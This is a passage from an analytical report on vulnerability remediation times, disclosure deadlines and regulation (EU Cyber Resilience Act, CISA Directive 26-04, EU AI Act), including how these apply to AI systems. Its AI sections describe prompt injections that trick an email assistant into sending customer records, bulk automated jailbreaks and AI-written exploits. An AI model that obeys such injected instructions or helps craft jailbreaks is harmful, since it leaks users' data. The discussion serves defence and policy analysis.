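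Qualys, which sells vulnerability management tools, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. It found that the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days even as the workload grew 78%, from 295.8 million instances (each being one flaw on one machine) to 527.3 million.

Nine days and 43 days can both be right. Suppose a company finds a flaw on 100 servers, patches 90 of them on day 9 and the last ten on day 43. The median time to patch an instance is nine days, but fully patching the flaw takes 43. The slowest machines also affect Verizon's figure but not the Qualys median. If the last ten servers took until day 90 the following year, the median would still be nine days.

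Qualys' nine-day figure covers only closed instances. Its survival analysis, described in *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* (Mitchell, 2026), also includes open ones and measures time from the day a flaw enters CISA's catalogue. Cyber Daily reports that, by this measure, 35% of instances were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. That left about 184 million instances open, compared with roughly 80 million the year before. If the share had stayed at 27%, the larger workload would have raised the number to about 142 million. So around 60% of the increase came from volume, and the rest from organisations closing a smaller share within 28 days.

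Synack, which sells penetration tests, reports that repair time fell from 63 days to 38. This doesn't contradict Verizon's figures, which cover published flaws that can affect thousands of machines. Synack measures repairs of flaws that testers found for its customers, who receive evidence for each flaw and may control the code or settings that contain many of them. Synack's figure also needs to be read alongside the share of flaws fixed, because repair time can fall when difficult flaws stay open.

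| Source | Flaws counted | What it measures | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | Flaws fixed through the Zero Day Initiative | Report to the vendor's release | Between 96 and 119 days every year |
| Verizon | Exploited flaws at each organisation | Time until fully patched | From 32 to 43 days |
| Qualys, closed instances | Exploited flaws on each machine | Detection to closure | Steady at 9 days |
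| Qualys, all instances | Exploited flaws on each machine | Share open 28 days after listing | From 27% to 35% |
| Synack | Flaws that its testers found | Repair time | From 63 to 38 days |

None of these series tracks AI-found flaws from discovery to installation. Tuskira estimates that the whole path takes an ordinary business three to five months, but it built that figure from typical stages rather than measuring completed cases.

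### Whether attackers are getting faster

A steady repair time can still leave organisations worse off if attackers need less time to exploit a flaw. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates the average time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. According to *SoK*, this was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 5 days for 2023 and minus 7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* quotes a Google estimate of minus 1 day for 2024.

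When the mean is negative, many attacks began before a patch existed, but a typical attack may not have. A few long-running secret attacks can move the mean a great deal. For example, if attackers first use six of ten flaws 5 days after the patch and the other four 25 days before it, the mean is (6 × 5 − 4 × 25) ÷ 10 = −7 days, while the median is 5 days after the patch.

CISA's catalogue shows no such fall. *SoK* measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing as exploited and found that the yearly median was between 2 and 5 days from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of entries were listed on or before the day of their CVE record, again without a trend. These figures cover only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days.

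The catalogue is poorly suited to detecting the change that Mandiant describes, because CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, which can be long after the first attack. If attackers began using secret flaws two months before the patch instead of one, the catalogue's dates might not change. Mandiant's estimate, however, can shift even if attackers haven't changed, because investigators who get better at tracing old intrusions will find earlier first attacks.

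FOSSA, a software vendor, cites figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that the median time from publication to CISA listing dropped from 8.5 days to 5 in one year. This is nearly the same interval that *SoK* measures, but the trend is different. Rapid7 may have included flaws listed after 90 days, which would raise its median and make it less stable.

AI can't explain most of the fall in Mandiant's series, because the series had already reached 5 days by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. In 2026, public attack code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record, later than the 1 to 2 days seen from 2020 to 2025. But tests show that faster attacks are possible. Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on browsers within hours of seeing the public patches. According to *SoK*, the records can't yet show whether defenders are keeping up or attackers have not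 adopted these tools at scale.

Attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Finding these flaws earlier can prevent the first attacks if the owner then repairs them, whereas installing patches faster can't. This is the best argument for AI discovery even when it adds to the backlog, and it is stronger for companies scanning their own code than for programmes that send reports to volunteers.

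### What carries over to flaws in AI systems

Reports of AI flaws are increasing too, and Bozdemir names prompt injection as one area of growth on HackerOne in 2025. Yet Cobalt's clients had fixed a larger share of their serious AI findings in its 2026 report than in the previous one. As with Anthropic's totals, the number of open flaws can grow even while the share fixed rises.

The limits on human attention should also apply to AI systems. A company that runs automated attacks on its own email assistant can change the assistant's permissions itself, much as Mozilla can repair Firefox. An outsider who sends 500 successful jailbreaks to a model supplier is closer to a programme that sends bulk reports to a maintainer. Someone at the supplier has to work out which jailbreaks exploit the same weakness and which matter.

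That sorting makes the ratio of found to fixed much less reliable for AI. An automated attacker could produce 10,000 different messages that trick the email assistant into sending customer records, and the redesign of 30 April would make all of them harmless. Counting each message as a flaw would give a ratio of 10,000 to 1 before the repair and no open findings after it. In ordinary software, separate bugs usually need separate patches, so the count better reflects how much work is needed.

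Ordinary software flaws also stay fixed more often than jailbreaks do. Each correct patch removes a bug, though practitioners disagree about whether AI will eventually find most of the bugs in existing code, and *SoK* found no sign that they were running out. Training a model against a jailbreak usually makes that jailbreak less likely to work, but attackers can keep trying new wordings, so suppliers may never run out of jailbreaks to fix.

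The delay in installing patches applies only partly to AI. When a supplier updates a model on its own servers, every customer gets the change at once, so there is no equivalent of Verizon's 43 days. Companies that run open-weight models themselves, or that have pinned an agent to an old version, still have to install the update.

The biggest difference is that a team training a filter can use extra successful attacks as training examples, whereas extra reports give a volunteer maintainer more work. Both the Rapid Response experiment and OpenAI's attacking model for Atlas use attacks this way. Faster discovery could therefore shorten the time to protection for AI systems even while the underlying flaws take longer to fix. The benefit depends on the filter not blocking too many legitimate requests, and when Anthropic trained a classifier this way, it blocked more of them.

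## When should a repair deadline start, and how long should it be?

A team with more findings than it can repair will finish some of them late, and deadlines affect which ones. Finders, regulators and customers all set deadlines, but they start counting from different events and want different results. Researchers usually publish when their deadline expires. The European Union's newest deadlines are for reporting to the authorities, and the US government's are for completing a repair.

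### Four events that can start the clock

Suppose the company with the email assistant puts off the redesign. Its own tester found the flaw on 10 March. An outside researcher reports the same flaw on 1 April, the company's logs show a real attack on 20 May, and the researcher publishes on 30 June. If a rule gave the company 30 days to repair the flaw, the due date would depend on the starting event:

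| Starting event | Date | Repair due | Days after discovery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal discovery | 10 March | 9 April | 30 | The company can avoid deadlines by testing less |
| Outside report | 1 April | 1 May | 52 | A flaw that only the company knows about has no deadline |
| Observed exploitation | 20 May | 19 June | 101 | An attack has to happen, and someone has to notice it |
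| Publication | 30 June | 30 July | 142 | Attackers learn of the flaw on the day the clock starts |

If no outsider had found the flaw, only internal discovery would have started a clock.

### The 90-day norm

In coordinated disclosure, the vendor usually gets up to 90 days to release a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized this period. In the example, the 90 days run from the report on 1 April to publication on 30 June. The norm limits how long the flaw stays secret, but it can't force a repair. If the vendor misses the date, the public learns about an unpatched flaw.

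Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, thinks AI has made the norm obsolete. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* sets out four assumptions that he says no longer hold:

- The finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.
- Any other researcher who finds it will take a while.
- The vendor has a comfortable head start on writing the patch.
- Attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into a working attack.

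His evidence comes from ordinary software. In April 2026 he reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free, and the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn security patches for React, a toolkit for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. In his third case, the finder of a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag had agreed on a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, so they could prepare patches together. Other people published details within hours, before any distributor had a patch, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

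Secrecy may fail even if the details don't leak. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about. His AI agents found it, and he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

These cases show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often they do. The cases also call for different remedies. The store's vendor had known about the flaw for weeks, so a shorter deadline might have helped. The Dirty Frag embargo was only five days long, so cutting 90 days to seven would have made no difference. With React, the patch already existed, and users needed to install it faster. Anand recommends shortening disclosure periods, installing patches immediately, and having vendors start counting when a report arrives instead of when they triage it.

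### The case for keeping a fixed period

A fixed period saves the finder from negotiating with every vendor and stops vendors from repeatedly asking for another month. Vendors and customers can plan for it. A period that varied with each flaw's severity would invite a dispute about severity before anyone started the repair.

The main argument against a very short deadline is that the repair may not be ready in time. Microsoft took months to fix EchoLeak, so publishing the details after seven days would have shown attackers how to steal company data long before the repair was ready. A rushed patch is also more likely to break the product, or to block only the reported attack, which can show attackers where to look for another.

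Whether a shorter limit helps depends on how much the vendor speeds up and how many attackers already know about the flaw. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to repair a flaw under a 90-day limit. Let s be the expected number of attacks a day while the flaw is secret, and p the number after publication. The 90-day limit leads to 60s attacks. A seven-day limit leads to

7s + (F − 7)p

where F is the day on which the hurried repair arrives, if it arrives after day 7. The shorter limit is better only if F is less than 7 + 53s/p. If publication makes attacks five times as common, the vendor has to finish by day 17. If so many attackers already know about the flaw that publication adds only a quarter more attacks, day 49 is soon enough.

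Anand is in effect arguing that s has moved closer to p. If he is right, shorter deadlines make sense for more flaws than they used to, but they still do harm when a vendor can't work any faster. The formula leaves out two factors. Some repairs fail, which is a reason for a longer deadline, and some customers switch off the product once they hear about the flaw, which is a reason for a shorter one.

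Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, puts more weight on capacity. The abstract of her article, reproduced in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure and for sustained investment in automated repair. More capacity would make a short deadline easier to meet.

### Hosted services and downloaded models

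The four assumptions behind the 90-day norm hold up differently for AI systems, depending on who runs the model.

| Assumption | Hosted AI service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| The finder is alone | Doubtful, because anyone with an account can try attacks | Doubtful, and the maker can't see who is trying |
| Other finders are slow | Doubtful, because attackers can automate their attempts | Doubtful, and no provider can limit the number of attempts |
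| The vendor has a head start | Often true, because the provider can add a filter before publication | True only for the next version |
| Attackers need time after a patch | Matters little, because every user gets the change at once | Matters little, because old copies stay vulnerable indefinitely |

A hosted provider can therefore meet a short deadline for blocking an attack, even when it needs much longer to retrain the model. Attackers also have no released patch to study, although they can probe the updated service. Publishing a jailbreak after the provider has blocked it is fairly safe for that provider's customers, but less safe for people who use other suppliers' models if it works on those too.

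The maker of a downloaded model can publish a better version but can't recall the old one, so no disclosure period protects the copies that people keep using. Delaying disclosure still has some value, because it gives the maker time to warn companies that have built products on the model, and those companies can add filters or reduce permissions. After that, secrecy mostly benefits attackers who already know about the flaw.

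### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the European Union. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available.

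*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) explains that a flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so a tester's successful attack doesn't count. If the Act covered the email assistant, the 24 hours would start on 20 May, when the company saw the attack in its logs, not on 10 March. The reporting duties also don't set a date for the repair.

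From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", with no stated number of days. Any product they put on the market will also have to be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", subject to a risk assessment. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops AI security agents, argues that each product's check for known vulnerabilities will soon be out of date, because an AI tool might find a new flaw a week later for around $100.

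The Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include a prompt injection that lets a stranger steal records. A jailbreak is harder to classify, since it may affect only the session of the user who typed it. Mayoral-Vilches calls the fit between prompt injection and the Act "a real question" and does not answer it.

Many AI services may fall outside the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers remote processing only if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product would lose a function without it. The Act would cover a phone app that depends on its maker's own AI server, but it might not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website or a model that the app's maker rents from an independent supplier. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, deals with cloud services in general.

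The Act exempts free and open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise. The maker of a downloadable model might therefore have no obligations under the Act if it gives the model away and the licence and published files meet the definition of open source. A maker who uses a free model to attract customers to a paid platform might still be covered.

### CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04

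The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. It tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to repair flaws in their systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency on four questions:

- Is the system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control?

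The CISA directive's repair deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A flaw that meets every criterion gets three days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. In CISA's early analysis of one large agency, 1% of cases had the three-day deadline and over 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to Tenable. Agencies must start meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026.

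Sorting the flaws may itself take time. Garrity, whose company sells vulnerability ratings, says in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVE records have the ratings that agencies need, so staff would have to judge the rest.

Sistany explains that the repair period starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue, or when the agency responsible for the repair records that one of its own systems has the flaw and updates a government dashboard, whichever comes first. An agency can therefore face a deadline before anyone has attacked it.

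The directive is poorly suited to AI flaws. CISA attaches its ratings to CVE identifiers, which jailbreaks rarely have. A prompt injection flaw with an identifier, such as EchoLeak, could in principle enter the catalogue, but an agency has nothing to install when the vendor fixes a hosted service. The directive works better for conventional flaws in AI software, such as the one in the Transformers library, because agencies can patch those themselves.

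### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. These providers must test their models with adversarial attacks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if an AI system leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

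Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The count starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

A jailbreak that a tester demonstrates without hurting anyone isn't a serious incident. It may still require action if it reveals a systemic risk, because the duty to mitigate applies even before harm occurs, but the Act doesn't set a number of days for acting.

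Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have protection against inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. Once that rule applies, it could plausibly cover the hidden instruction in David C's CV example. Article 15 too sets no deadline for repairing an individual flaw.

### Whether a vendor's own knowledge can start a legal deadline

Sistany claims that a vendor's internal knowledge of a flaw doesn't trigger any law that applies to vendors. He thinks regulators wait for exploitation because they can see a breach but not a company's private list of flaws. For the flaws they can't see, they instead require companies to have a process. If he is right, a vendor can legally find a serious flaw, rate it, postpone the repair and tell nobody.

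His claim is mostly right about duties to report. Under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, these duties begin only after an attack or harm. But he overstates it when he writes that a third party must observe the exploitation. The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) covers any actively exploited vulnerability that the manufacturer "becomes aware of", and the manufacturer could learn of one from its own logs. With a hosted AI model, the provider's logs may be the only evidence of exploitation.

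The claim is weaker for duties to repair. Sistany treats the 2027 requirements as obligations to run a process, not to fix any particular finding before a release. But a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a confirmed, exploitable flaw in its own tracker isn't "known". Knowing about a flaw therefore seems to create a duty to repair it, though the risk assessment leaves the manufacturer some room, and enforcement will be difficult because an authority may not see the tracker until much later.

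American procurement rules come closer to a counter-example. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, will require certified providers to follow new rules on detecting, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities from 7 December 2026, and will revoke the certification of those still not following them after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). The rules require ongoing mitigation and repair whether or not an attack has occurred. However, a provider can avoid a full repair by mitigating a flaw until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. The rules are also conditions for selling to the government rather than a general duty on vendors, though Sistany expects procurement to be the fastest route to such duties.

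Directive 26-04, which Sistany cites as an exception, is narrower than he suggests. It binds agencies, and it binds contractors only through their contracts. An agency that records a flaw on its dashboard has usually found that one of its machines has a published flaw, which is different from a vendor discovering a flaw nobody else knows about.

Sistany's explanation of why the directive can work is more persuasive. CISA first required agencies to send it vulnerability data automatically, or by hand every two weeks, and then attached deadlines to those data. An agency that looked for fewer vulnerabilities would leave a visible gap in the record. Without such a record, Sistany warns, a deadline that starts with internal discovery becomes a "tax on looking", and he predicts that organizations would find fewer vulnerabilities as a result. He admits that his coverage ratio has the same weakness.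 The 2027 repair duties may test this prediction, because they refer to known flaws and no outside body will hold a list of them.

A compliance specialist disagreed with Sistany, arguing that vendors will repair flaws early to avoid having to send a 24-hour warning. Sistany accepts that this incentive affects which flaws vendors repair first, but doubts that it increases the number they can repair. The incentive also favours flaws that outsiders are likely to find over those that would do the most damage. He concedes that this bias would shrink if AI made every kind of flaw easy for outsiders to find.

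An independent record would be harder to build for AI flaws. A scanner can often recognise a published software flaw from the version number on a machine, but nobody can tell from a model's version number whether a newly worded prompt will get past its safeguards. To start the deadline at discovery, a regulator would need outside testers with regular access to the system and a rule for deciding when two successful prompts count as the same flaw.
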